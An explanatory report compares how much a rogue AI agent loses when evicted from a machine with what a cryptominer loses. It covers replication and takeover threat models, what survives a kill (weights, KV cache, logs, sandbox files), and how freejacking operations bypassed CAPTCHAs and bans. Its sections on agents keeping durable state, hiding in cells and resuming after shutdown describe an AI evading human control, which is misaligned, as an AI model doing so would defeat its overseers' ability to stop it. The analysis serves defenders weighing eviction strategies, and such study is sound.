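# Persistent state and long sessions: does eviction cost a rogue AI agent more than it costs a cryptominer?

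## What does it mean to evict an AI agent or a cryptominer?

Eviction is the forced removal of a running program from the machine it uses. It can be routine, as when a data centre needs the machine for another customer, or hostile, as when an owner discovers an unauthorised program. A cryptominer is a program that earns cryptocurrency by computing hashes, often on machines it has no right to use, and cloud companies have been removing miners from their computers for years. AI agents are newer programs, in which a language model is connected to software that lets it pursue a goal for hours by running commands, browsing the web and writing files. AI safety researchers worry about rogue agents, which run without the knowledge or permission of any human responsible for them, and eviction is the obvious remedy.

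How well eviction works depends partly on what the program loses. A miner that stops on one machine and restarts on another loses a few seconds of work. An agent six hours into a job may lose the record of what it has done, its unfinished files and a working environment that took most of those hours to set up. If that loss is large and hard to avoid, defenders can keep a rogue agent from finishing anything by interrupting it often enough, even if they don't catch every copy. If the agent can resume where it stopped, interruption achieves little, and defenders have to cut off its supply of machines altogether.

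### Renting a machine and losing it

Much of this computing happens in the cloud, on computers that companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft own and rent out. The provider's software divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers with their own memory and disk, and customers usually rent these rather than whole servers. A rented virtual machine is called an instance. The customer starts it with a command, pays by the hour or the second, and can usually get another within minutes. A container is an isolated compartment that shares an operating system with other containers and starts faster than a full virtual machine.

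A program can lose its instance in several ways, which differ mostly in what survives. If the hardware fails or the program runs out of memory, the process crashes, but the account, the right to start again and usually the disk remain. In a preemption, the provider takes back a spot instance, a machine rented at a discount on the condition that the provider may reclaim it at short notice. The renter loses the machine and anything stored only in its memory, but may order another immediately if one is available. A free tier, the allowance of free computing that providers offer to attract customers, runs out at a date or usage limit the customer knew in advance.

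When a provider bans a customer, closing the account can shut down every instance under it and remove the stored files. This is hostile eviction, in which someone wants the program gone for good and acts against its accounts and storage too. After a crash or a preemption, nobody minds if the program comes back. An intruder on a hacked server has no account to lose, but it also faces hostile eviction once the owner notices it, wipes the machine and fixes the vulnerability.

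### What an agent consists of

At the bottom of every agent lie the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Training fixes them, and no single session changes them. On their own they only turn one piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The rest of the work falls to the harness, the ordinary software that feeds the model its input, runs its tool calls and keeps its records. (Older papers call it scaffolding.)

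Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, described the loop in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Their harness sent the model a prompt with a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and a list of available actions. The model could write out its reasoning before naming its next action. The harness carried out that action on a virtual machine, added the reasoning, action and result to the prompt, and sent it all back. One such exchange is called a turn. The text accumulated so far, from the original instructions to the latest tool result, is called the context.

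The model itself keeps no memory from one turn to the next. It rereads the session from its context each turn, so the harness has to store that text somewhere. The simplest agent that Kinniment and colleagues built could read only a limited amount of text at once. When the context grew too long, the harness dropped the earliest actions. It also saved long outputs to a file that the agent could open later, so part of what the agent needed for its job was on disk rather than in its context.

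Tools are the actions the harness offers, such as running commands, browsing the web or delegating to a second agent. The commands run in a sandbox, usually a container or a virtual machine, which is isolated to keep mistakes from spreading. Over a long session, the sandbox fills up with downloaded code, installed packages and half-finished files.

Whether an agent's weights sit on the same machine as its harness or on a company's remote servers matters a great deal for eviction. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran agents of both kinds in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The Claude and GPT models worked through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to a company's model and get text back. Those agents had no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of an open model to copy instead. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone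 can download, ran on the same machine as their harness, using one or two data-centre graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Once such an agent had copied itself in full to a new machine, the copy depended on nothing outside that machine.

The harness of an agent that works through an API is a small program that will run on almost any instance, so a replacement instance is cheap and quick to find. But the agent depends on a customer account, and the company that serves the model can stop every copy on that account by cancelling one key. An agent that runs its own weights can't be stopped this way, but it needs more hardware. The smallest Qwen model in the experiment has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at the common two bytes each. Before the agent can run on a new machine, that file has to be copied there, and the machine needs a processor with enough memory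 to hold it.

### Where the worry comes from

The 2023 METR paper gave the field its first working definition of an agent that could keep itself going. Kinniment and colleagues called the ability autonomous replication and adaptation, and said that a system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
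- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy has failed and try another.

The list deliberately leaves out stealing the weights, because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be useful for judging risk after a leak or a theft, when the weights might already be available. They then tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, on twelve tasks that they thought easier than the real thing. The agents managed only the easiest. One of the twelve was to write a script that starts the agent again whenever its virtual machine restarts, which is the simplest form of recovery from eviction. Other developers drew up similar lists. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares METR's model with OpenAI's "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation",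 and finds self-replication among the core abilities in each.

In November 2024 METR moved from listing abilities to describing a sequence of events, which it called the rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues credit this model with making agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown a separate class of threat. The sequence starts with agents already running outside anyone's control. They get money, buy compute with it, and run more copies of themselves, which can earn more money. When the authorities notice and try to shut the population down, the agents resist by spreading over hidden clusters of machines. METR claimed that it would be impractical for the authorities to find and shut down these clusters. The model's authors disagreed about how large the population might become.

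Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, illustrated the growth step with a graphics processor that rents for a dollar an hour. An agent that earns less than that stops running when its money runs out. One that steadily earns two dollars an hour can pay for itself and one copy, the copy can do the same, and the number of agents keeps doubling until something stops it. Segerie expected growth to plateau eventually, but he thought that by then an agent able to adapt fully would be impossible to remove, because it could lie dormant on local computers and would need to survive in only one place to spread again.

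An AI agent may not need superhuman skill to hide. If it has money, it can pay people to buy gaming graphics cards from shops and plug them in. If its copies split into many separate cells, each with its own suppliers and security, investigators have no central target. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds the evolutionary argument that, if copies vary, those better at evading detection or resisting interference will crowd out the rest. If that is right, an incomplete campaign of evictions would do some harm, because it would remove the copies that are worst at hiding and leave room for the better ones.

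One commenter on Segerie's post had a good reply to all this, arguing that agents of roughly human ability would have to operate at the fringes of society and constantly avoid detection, while trying to keep pace with the leading laboratories on a fraction of their computing power. Once they spent serious money, they would also have to fool ordinary law enforcement. The commenter added that replication began as a benchmark, a concrete thing to measure that accompanies other dangers, and that people had since mistaken it for a danger in its own right. The reply seems right about agents that try to compete with the laboratories, but it is weaker against agents that only try to persist, which can stay small and don't need to keep up with anyone.

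METR has since used unusual access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to study whether the agents these companies run internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected robustness to grow substantially within months, so this finding may soon be out of date. The finding is also consistent with the claim about hidden clusters, because a company searching its own data centres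 controls the machines, accounts and logs, unlike police looking for graphics cards in rented offices on three continents.

### Why miners are the precedent

Cryptominers are a common comparison for rogue AI agents because providers have spent a long time trying to deny them computing power, and their operators have a clear financial motive to keep getting it. Like a cryptominer on someone else's machine, a rogue agent would use processor time without fully paying for it. Cryptomining operators get that time through free tiers, stolen payment cards, hijacked customer accounts and badly secured servers, and an agent could use the same routes. Providers have responded with identity checks, low limits for new accounts, monitoring for suspicious use, and bans.

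Eviction has not got rid of cryptominers. One reason is that an evicted miner has little to recover, since each guess at a hash is independent of the last, and the operator can start the program somewhere else. Whether this precedent is discouraging for the control of AI agents depends on whether an evicted agent also has little to recover, and there are two views on that.

One view is that eviction hurts an agent far more than a miner because the agent carries state, meaning that its next action depends on what it has read, tried and built so far. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran into this problem with its own hosted agents. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first design that put the session (a log of everything that had happened), the harness and the sandbox into a single container. If the container failed, the session was lost, so engineers had to try to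 revive unresponsive containers. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says of this kind of set-up that "when the container dies, the run dies with it". An agent built that way will never finish a job that needs ten uninterrupted hours if it is evicted every five.

The opposing position is that ordinary engineering makes agents about as resilient as miners. The evidence comes from the same company, Anthropic, which moved the log out of the container. The harness now writes each event to outside storage as it happens. If the harness crashes, a new one starts, fetches the log and resumes from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can retry in a fresh container. Engineers call this state externalization, which means keeping whatever must survive in a durable store, outside the machine that does the work. These techniques are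 decades old. With them, the agent on the ten-hour job could lose its machine every five hours and still finish.

Anthropic was describing its own product, though, and it gives no figures for how much work is still lost in a failure. A new container is built from a standard recipe, so anything the agent had installed or partly written in the old one is missing unless it was saved elsewhere. The log also sits on storage owned by the company running the agent, which has every reason to protect it. A rogue agent would need durable storage too, and would have to keep it on an account or machine that a defender could also find and shut down.

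## Why does a cryptominer lose so little when it is killed?

Mining Bitcoin means guessing numbers until one works. The miner takes a block header, which summarises a batch of recent transactions, adds a number it can vary freely (the nonce), and computes a hash of the result. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random, and nobody can predict that number without computing it. If the hash falls below the network's current threshold, the miner has found a valid block and earns the reward. Otherwise it changes the nonce and tries again.

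*Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (Rosenfeld, 2011) gives the chance that a single hash succeeds as 1/(2³² × D), where D is a difficulty level that the network adjusts from time to time. Each hash is in effect an independent draw, so even a trillion failures don't help the miner find a success, and it has no reason to record them.

### A search that never gets closer

Suppose that each hash succeeds with probability p and that the miner computes h hashes a second. The chance that all of them fail for t seconds is (1 − p)^(ht). Because p is tiny, this is very nearly

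P(T > t) = e^(−t/m), where m = 1/(ph).

T is the time until the first success and m is its average. Now suppose that s seconds have already gone by without a block. The chance of waiting at least another t seconds is

P(T > s + t | T > s) = e^(−(s+t)/m) / e^(−s/m) = e^(−t/m) = P(T > t).

The answer doesn't depend on the time already spent. Mathematicians call a waiting time with this property memoryless. *Double spend races* (2017) works in the other direction and derives the exponential formula from this property, which must hold because every new hash starts the work from scratch.

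Rosenfeld gives the example of Bob, a miner whose computer makes a billion hashes a second. At the difficulty Rosenfeld assumes, Bob has a 1.18% chance of earning anything on a given day, and his average wait for a block is 84 days. If he mines for 60 days and finds nothing, his average wait from then on is still 84 days. If someone then kills his program and he needs ten minutes to restart it, his average wait becomes 84 days and ten minutes. He loses only those ten minutes, because the 60 days of mining had not brought him any closer to finding a block.

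Rosenfeld contrasts mining with projects whose length people can estimate in advance, where any work done shortens the time remaining. Most jobs people give AI agents are like these projects, so an agent has progress to lose.

### How a pool pays

A small miner needs steadier income than one large payment every few months, so it joins a pool, whose members search for blocks together and divide the rewards. *Cryptominers' Anatomy* (Dahan, 2025) describes the exchange for Monero, a currency that people can mine on ordinary processors. The miner logs in, and the pool sends back a job, which includes the data to hash and an identifier. The miner looks for a hash that meets a much easier threshold than the network's. It submits this hash, called a share, and the pool checks it and credits it to a wallet, the address that receives the money.

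Shares measure effort because miners can only find them by doing the same work that finds blocks. In Rosenfeld's account of Bitcoin pools, one hash in 2³² is a share on average, and one share in D is also a full block. A miner can't send in its ordinary shares and collect the reward for a full block itself. *Socially Optimal Mining Pools* (2017) explains that the data the miner hashes includes the owner's identity, so a block found on the pool's job pays only the pool.

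How soon a miner is paid depends on the pool's rules. Under pay-per-share, the pool pays a fixed amount for each share as soon as it receives it, and takes the risk of a long wait for a block. In a proportional pool, shares count towards the next block the pool finds. Under pay-per-last-N-shares, the reward for each block goes to the most recent N shares, whoever sent them. The pool keeps the count under all of these rules, so a miner that has stopped has the same claim for the shares it submitted as one that is still running. Rosenfeld notes that mining intermittently can make income more erratic but doesn't change the average payment per share in a fair pool.

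A miner can even earn more by leaving a pool partway through a round. In a proportional pool, a long round splits the same reward among more shares, so mining early in a round pays better on average than mining late. Rosenfeld calculates that a miner earns the most by switching elsewhere once the round reaches 43.5% of its average length. Pool operators had to invent new payment rules to stop miners from deliberately leaving early.

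### What a kill destroys

hyc (2019), in *RandomX benchmark on 32 core Ampere eMAG ARM server*, timed RandomX, the hash function that Monero uses. One thread managed about 62 hashes a second and two threads about 125, so a single hash took a thread 16 milliseconds.

Suppose a miner has two such threads, and the pool has set the threshold so that the miner finds a share every 30 seconds on average. If someone kills it 29 seconds after its last share, the only work lost is the unfinished hash on each thread, which is at most 16 milliseconds of work. The 3,600 or so hashes computed since the last share had already failed, so they brought the next share no closer. The average wait for that share was 30 seconds just before the kill, and it will be 30 seconds again after the restart.

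A kill can also destroy a share that the miner has found but not yet delivered. If delivery takes a tenth of a second, this will happen in about one kill in 300 and cost the miner 30 seconds of earnings. Averaged over all kills, that is another tenth of a second of earnings. The loss does not depend on how long the miner has been running.

A hash function that required more computation would make little difference. In *RandomX v2 testing*, the developer SChernykh describes a successor whose hash takes about one and a half times as many operations. On the same hardware, that would raise the time lost on an unfinished hash to roughly 24 milliseconds.

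### Starting again

The replacement machine first has to download the mining program, which is usually a few megabytes, whereas the weights of the smallest agent in the self-replication experiment by Air and colleagues take up 54 gigabytes. The machine also needs the pool's address and the wallet's name, which fit on one line of a command.

Monero miners then have to build a large table in memory. RandomX has a fast mode for mining, which needs 2,080 mebibytes (about 2.2 gigabytes) of memory, and a slow mode for checking other people's results, which needs 256 mebibytes. On hyc's server, 32 threads built the full table in about 2.5 seconds. A miner with two threads would need about 21 seconds, because extra threads speed up all but the first 1.2 seconds of the work. If this miner lost its machine every hour and found a new one immediately, it would spend 0.6% of its time rebuilding the table.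 Uninterrupted miners also have to rebuild it, since the table's key changes every 2,048 blocks, or about every 2.8 days.

Finding the next machine takes longer than building the table. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a campaign against customers of Amazon's cloud, which Amazon first detected on 2 November 2025. The intruders had stolen login credentials, and their miners were running within ten minutes of the first access. Ten minutes is almost thirty times as long as it takes to build the table on two threads, and it does not include any time spent stealing the credentials.

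AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found that these intruders began by checking how many machines each account would let them start. They also switched on termination protection, which blocks the ordinary command for deleting a machine until someone switches the protection off. They probably did this to keep using the machine and the stolen account for as long as they could, since both were worth much more to them than the 16 milliseconds of work a miner loses when it is killed.

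### A business built on eviction

The best-documented example of mining under constant eviction is PURPLEURCHIN, an operation named by the security company Sysdig. *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes how it mined on free tiers, a practice known as freejacking. GitHub, where programmers store and test their code, gave each free account 2,000 minutes (about 33 hours) of computing a month on a two-core machine. The operators used a repository (a GitHub project folder) for a day or two before moving to another. Some repositories disappeared while Sysdig was watching, and Morin could not tell whether GitHub or the operators had removed them.

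Software did nearly all the work. One program opened a web browser behind a randomly chosen network address, filled in the sign-up form with simulated keystrokes, got past the CAPTCHA (the puzzle meant to keep bots out) and collected the confirmation email from the operators' own mail server. It passed the new username and access token to a control server, which added them to a list and then sent each account on the list a command to download and start the miner. The miners got their work from a relay, which held the wallet addresses and the payments, so the operators kept a GitHub account's earnings even after they lost the account.

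Sysdig found that the operation had more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 accounts at the hosting company Heroku and 900 at Buddy, a software-testing service. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later obtained more than 250 gigabytes of the operation's own data. *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, which Unit 42 published in January 2023, attributes the campaign to a group in South Africa that it calls Automated Libra. The group had created more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku. At its peak in November 2022, it was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute. One GitHub puzzle asked the user to pick out a spiral galaxy, and the group's script solved it by measuring the distribution of red tones in each picture.

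Unit 42 traced the activity back to August 2019, so the operation had lasted more than three years even though every account it used would run out or be closed. The group had split its software into containers, so that one could fail or be replaced without disturbing the rest. It used more than 40 wallets, and some of its containers sold the coins automatically. On paid services, it used stolen or invented card details, ran the machines until it reached the limit, and left the bill unpaid, though one of the largest debts Unit 42 found was only $190.

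The operation may not have made much money. Morin estimated that several thousand free accounts would earn $137 while using about $103,000 worth of GitHub's computing. At Morin's figure of $15 of computing a month per account, that is nearly 7,000 accounts earning two cents each. At that rate, all 130,000 accounts would have earned about $2,600 in a month. Morin thought money was the most probable motive, but also considered that the operation might be a trial run for something more valuable, preparation for an attack on a small currency, or a decoy. PURPLEURCHIN is therefore good evidence that a miner can survive endless eviction, but it is weaker evidence that the miner can make much money.

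### What does hurt a miner

Each account earned two cents, so the operators could afford to lose accounts only because replacing them cost almost nothing. The number of machines they could keep running equaled the new accounts they opened per minute multiplied by the minutes each account lasted. Four accounts a minute with 2,000 free minutes each would keep 8,000 machines running around the clock. (Unit 42 did not measure how many accounts used their full allowance, so the real number was probably lower.) If GitHub had closed every account after an hour, the same rate of sign-ups would have supported only 240 machines, a 97% loss of capacity, even though each closure would still have destroyed only a few milliseconds of work.

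Providers can also slow down sign-ups. By the time of Sysdig's report, many had introduced harder CAPTCHAs or asked for a valid credit card. The Record's *Crypto mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* describes similar abuse at the hosting services Render and Okteto, and companies that withdrew their free tiers because of it. Withdrawing a free tier works, but honest customers lose it too.

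The other weak point is the pool. Dahan, a researcher at the security company Akamai, targeted a six-year-old mining campaign whose hijacked computers reached their pool through several proxies, relays like PURPLEURCHIN's. Pools spend computing time checking every share, so most of them temporarily ban anyone who sends a run of invalid ones. Dahan wrote a tool that logged in to the campaign's central proxy as if it were another hijacked computer and submitted bad shares that were just good enough to pass the proxy's own checks. The proxy forwarded them, the pool banned it, and the proxy's output fell from 3.3 million hashes a second to zero. A defender would have had to shut down about 26,000 two-thread machines to achieve the same by eviction.

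Dahan estimated that the campaign's income dropped by 76%, from almost $50,000 a year to $12,000, and wrote that banning the other proxies as well could have brought it to zero. The dollar figures are yearly rates calculated from the hash rate around the time of the test. Dahan does not report how long the operators took to recover.

A second test stopped mining only temporarily. It targeted a campaign with no proxy, in which each hijacked computer carried the wallet address and connected to the pool directly. The pool banned any wallet for an hour if more than 1,000 miners were using it at once, so Dahan logged in thousands of times under the operators' wallet. Mining stopped, but the campaign's hash rate recovered when Dahan ended the logins. To get around the ban, the operators would have had to change the address on every hijacked computer, whereas an honest miner could have switched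 to a new wallet in moments.

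## What does a working agent hold, and what dies with the machine?

For most of a session, an AI agent that uses a hosted model keeps less in memory than a Monero miner. The miner's table takes 2.2 gigabytes, whereas Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured about 185 megabytes for a coding agent between bursts of activity in *AgentCgroup*. A replacement miner can compute an identical table in seconds, so nobody saves it. Much of what an agent holds is also large but easy to replace. However, some of the smallest parts can't be recovered if the only copy was on the lost machine.

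The table lists what an agent may hold after a few hours of work, assuming a context of 100,000 tokens. A token is a unit of text that a model reads, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The KV cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to process its whole context again for each new token.

| What the agent holds | Typical size | Where it usually sits | Does it die with the machine? | How to rebuild it |
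|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 54 to 750 GB | Disk and graphics memory of the machine that runs the model | Yes, unless a company hosts the model elsewhere | Download and load them again |
| KV cache | 89 MB to 33 GB | Graphics memory, sometimes with a copy on disk | Yes, unless a company hosts the model elsewhere | Process the context again |
| Context | About 0.45 MB | The harness's memory, often with a log on disk | Yes, unless the log is in outside storage | Read the log; without one, there is no exact way |
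| Notes and memory files | Kilobytes | Sandbox disk or outside storage | Only if the disk goes too | Fetch a copy, or write them again from the context |
| Files and installed packages | 3 to 17 GB, plus the agent's additions | Sandbox disk | Only if the disk goes too | Start from the standard image, then restore or redo the additions |
| Running processes | 185 MB, with bursts to 4 GB | Main memory | Yes | Start them again |
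| Connections and logins | Bytes to kilobytes | Main memory; saved logins on disk | Connections always; saved logins only with the disk | Reconnect and log in again |

### Loading the weights

The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has 753.3 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, according to the hosting company Featherless (*GLM-5.3*, 2026). At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, 14 times as much as the smallest model in the self-replication experiment by Air and colleagues.

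Downloading a file of that size would take ten minutes over a 10-gigabit connection and 100 minutes over a 1-gigabit connection. Copying the weights from disk to graphics memory at 5 gigabytes a second would add two and a half minutes. These times are size divided by speed, and real transfers rarely sustain the full speed of the line. The new machine would also need at least ten graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. The 54-gigabyte model would take 43 seconds to download over the faster connection and 11 seconds to load, and it would need only one such processor.

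An agent that uses a hosted model skips all of this. Its new machine only has to start the harness and send the context to the company's servers, where the weights are already in memory. Half a megabyte of text takes well under a second to send, even over a home connection.

### The KV cache

When a model predicts the next token, each of its layers looks back at the earlier tokens. To make this possible, the layer computes two lists of numbers for every token. The key determines how relevant that token is to later ones, and the value holds the information they take from it. Neither changes when more text arrives, so the software keeps them instead of computing them again. Each layer does this work in several parallel units called heads, and the head dimension is the length of one list. The size of the cache is then:

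bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, apply the formula to Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token.

A context of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 33 gigabytes of cache. Kfir and Kfir put ordinary text at about 4.5 bytes per token, so the text takes up 0.45 megabytes. The cache is about 73,000 times larger than the text.

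The formula closely matches measurements on real servers. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) compares the formula's predictions with the memory that 40 requests occupied on a 36-layer model. The median ratio of measured to predicted size was 1.0019, and no request was off by more than about 1%. Bigger models don't need proportionally bigger caches. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives cache sizes at 128,000 tokens of 41.9 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 and 66.1 gigabytes for the 405-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, which has almost six times as many parameters.

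Newer designs have shrunk the cache much further. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its model has 40 layers, but most of them reuse entries that another layer has stored, so multiplying by the number of layers would give far too high a figure. The published configuration allows a different calculation:

- Three layers in the first half of the model each store one entry for every two tokens, which makes 1.5 entries per token.
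- One layer in the second half stores one entry for every token, bringing the total to 2.5.
- Each entry holds 512 numbers of content and 128 numbers for searching, at 4 bits each. With their scaling factors, these take up 288 and 68 bytes, or 356 bytes together.

The result is 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token, the figure DeepSeek gives. Each layer also keeps a small cache for the most recent 128 tokens, which doesn't grow with the context. At that rate, 100,000 tokens take up 89 megabytes, 1/368 of what Llama-3.3-70B needs. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much per token as this one. The 89 megabytes is still about 200 times the size of the text.

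### Rebuilding the cache

*MosaicKV* (2026) divides a model's work into prefill, which processes the input, and decode, which generates the output one token at a time. An agent that has lost its KV cache but still has its context must run prefill again on the whole context. Prefill can process many tokens at once, so it is much faster than generating the same text.

Llama-3.3-70B needs about 27 quadrillion arithmetic operations to process 100,000 tokens. About 14 quadrillion come from performing two operations per parameter for each token, and about 13 quadrillion from relating every token to all the earlier ones. Holding both the weights and the cache takes at least three graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, they would finish in a little over 20 seconds. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion of its parameters for each token during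 prefill, which cuts the per-parameter operations to about a ninth. These are estimates rather than measured speeds, and a busy or badly configured server would take longer.

Saving the cache would not help a relocated agent much. Downloading a 33-gigabyte cache over a 10-gigabit connection takes 26 seconds, about as long as recomputing it from half a megabyte of text. Kfir and Kfir note that any change to the model or to the fixed instructions at the start makes the saved copy useless. They treat the text as the real record and the cache as a way to save computing. With the same model and text, recomputing the cache is mathematically equivalent to restoring it, apart from small rounding differences on real hardware. An agent that loses its cache therefore takes longer to resume but loses no information.

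A hosted model's cache may survive when the agent's own machine dies. DeepSeek keeps the main part of the cache on solid-state disks for at least 72 hours, so an agent that sends the same context from another machine the next day could reuse most of the earlier computation. Featherless charges $1.40 for GLM-5.3's input and $0.26 for cached input, presumably per million tokens. At the full rate, 100,000 tokens would cost 14 cents.

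### The context and the notes

Zheng and colleagues take a much gloomier view. They compare agents with other cloud programs and say that terminating an agent loses all the model's context, which "cannot be checkpointed or migrated". If that were true of agents in general, every evicted agent would have to start over.

It seems to be true only when the harness and the sandbox share a container, as they did in these experiments and in Anthropic's first design. Anthropic's later harness logs the session to outside storage, and *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. A controller outside the sandbox holds the conversation and the record of actions, and the system destroys idle sandboxes to free memory. It did so an average of 397 times per run in one set of live runs on software tasks. Zhang and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy when they compared agents with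 and without the system. The controller stayed up throughout, so the experiment supports keeping the context outside the sandbox but doesn't test what happens when the machine holding that context disappears.

Agents also write notes for themselves, such as a plan, a list of things already tried or a file of lessons from earlier sessions. These take up a few kilobytes and are trivial to copy, although how well a new instance can work from them depends on what the old one wrote down. Where the notes are stored matters more than their size. If an agent keeps them only in the sandbox while its harness logs the conversation elsewhere, wiping the sandbox destroys the notes but not the much longer conversation they summarise.

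### Files and packages

A sandbox starts from an image, a packaged copy of an operating system with the software the job needs. The images Zheng and colleagues used ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 gigabytes and averaged 3.5. That average is about seven times the size of a typical image for a small web service. A 10-gigabit connection could download the average image in three seconds and the largest in 14.

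Starting the container took far longer than that. Even with the image already on the machine, start-up accounted for 31 to 48% of total task time. The median task lasted eight minutes, so start-up would take about two and a half to four minutes. Most of the delay came from the container software, which had to reassign ownership of the files in the image before the agent could begin.

Zhang and colleagues had much shorter delays. Destroying and rebuilding a sandbox took them about two seconds each time on the software tasks and four on data-analysis tasks. But they rebuilt the sandboxes on the same host, and an agent that has to move would also need time to find a machine and download the image. The gap between minutes and seconds suggests that much of the start-up time comes from how engineers set up the container and could be avoided.

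An image restores none of the agent's own additions. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) includes programs left running among these, along with files and packages. The conversation may record the command that installed a package, but that record doesn't install the package on a new machine. More than three-quarters of turns change nothing that recovery needs, so the additions are easier to track than the length of a session suggests.

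### Processes and connections

Zheng and colleagues also measured what an agent keeps in main memory. They ran 144 software-repair tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sampled each container's memory every second. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 through an API for 33 tasks and GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor for the other 111. With either model, the harness used a steady 185 megabytes or so. Tool calls such as running tests or installing packages temporarily raised the total to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes.

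Memory use was highest during work on a medical-imaging library, when it reached 4,060 megabytes, over 15 times the average for that task. It returned to about 230 megabytes within seconds. An eviction at the peak would have erased 4 gigabytes of data but lost little work, because the average shell command took four to six seconds and the agent could have run it again.

These were short tasks on one harness, and longer sessions may leave more running or in memory. An agent might start a database that its later commands depend on, or spend twenty minutes loading and cleaning data in a Python session whose variables exist only in memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore let their system destroy a sandbox only between actions, and only if no later action needs a running program or an open connection and everything that must survive is in folders the system saves. The agents met these conditions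 after 93.4% of actions in the software tasks and after all actions in the data-analysis tasks. Otherwise, the system kept the sandbox running.

Losing the machine always ends its open connections. The agent can usually open new ones, but a remote command or upload may have stopped halfway. Logins are less fragile because a website typically recognises a returning visitor by a short piece of text that the browser can save to disk. A copy of that text may work from a new machine, unless the site ties it to the old one or accepts it only once.

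### Small losses that matter

Suppose an agent spends 90 minutes debugging a program and discovers that it fails only when the server's clock is set to a particular time zone. The finding fits in a sentence of about 100 bytes. If the harness has logged it to storage outside the machine, a replacement agent reads it during its first prefill and carries on. If the only copy was in the lost machine's memory, the replacement has to rediscover it and may not succeed.

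Unlike a miner rebuilding its table, an agent restarted from the beginning doesn't reliably recreate what it held, because the model's choices vary from run to run. Zheng and colleagues gave an agent the same software task three times. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, and the agent chose a different strategy and changed different files each time.

Weights, by contrast, usually take up hundreds of gigabytes, but anyone can download them again. The exception is a rogue agent running on stolen, unpublished weights. If its only copy is on the machine that a defender wipes, the agent loses the model permanently, because it can't reconstruct the weights from logs of its work.

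## How much work does an eviction destroy?

Eviction sets a program back in four ways. The program loses any unsaved work and has to do it again. It then makes no progress until it is working on another machine. That machine costs money, and during the downtime the program may miss something it could have earned or done.

The price of the machine is usually small. According to *ShuntServe* (2026), the major cloud providers sell spot instances at discounts of up to 90%, so an agent that can only find a replacement at the full rate might pay ten times as much per hour. An agent that uses a hosted model also pays for the model to reread its context. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The median model call read 119,000 tokens from the cache, which costs about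 6 cents at recent Claude Opus prices. If the cache expires during the downtime, the same tokens cost about 60 cents.

A miner's missed opportunity is its downtime, because it would have kept computing hashes at its usual rate, but an agent's depends on what it was doing. Yu (2026), in *Bridging Agent Semantics with Spot Capacity*, observes that the model calls in a long agent job differ in how urgent they are and how much work it takes to replay them. A ten-minute interruption hardly matters to an agent that is tidying up old code, but an agent halfway through a purchase may find the offer gone when it resumes. No general formula covers such cases, so the arithmetic below counts only lost work and downtime.

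### Finishing a job without checkpoints

Suppose a job needs W hours of work and evictions occur at random, at an average rate of r per hour of running time. Each eviction causes D hours of downtime. The agent saves no progress, so it restarts from the beginning after each eviction and needs W hours without one to finish.

The chance that one attempt succeeds is e^(−rW). An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the agent needs e^(rW) attempts. The last one succeeds and the other e^(rW) − 1 end in eviction. Since evictions come r times per running hour, dividing their number by r gives the total running time, including the final attempt. Each eviction also adds D hours of downtime, so the expected time to finish is

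(1/r + D)(e^(rW) − 1).

*Checkpointing strategies for parallel jobs*, by Bougeret, Casanova and colleagues, proves a more general result that includes the time a program takes to save and reload its state. If the program does neither, the result reduces to this formula.

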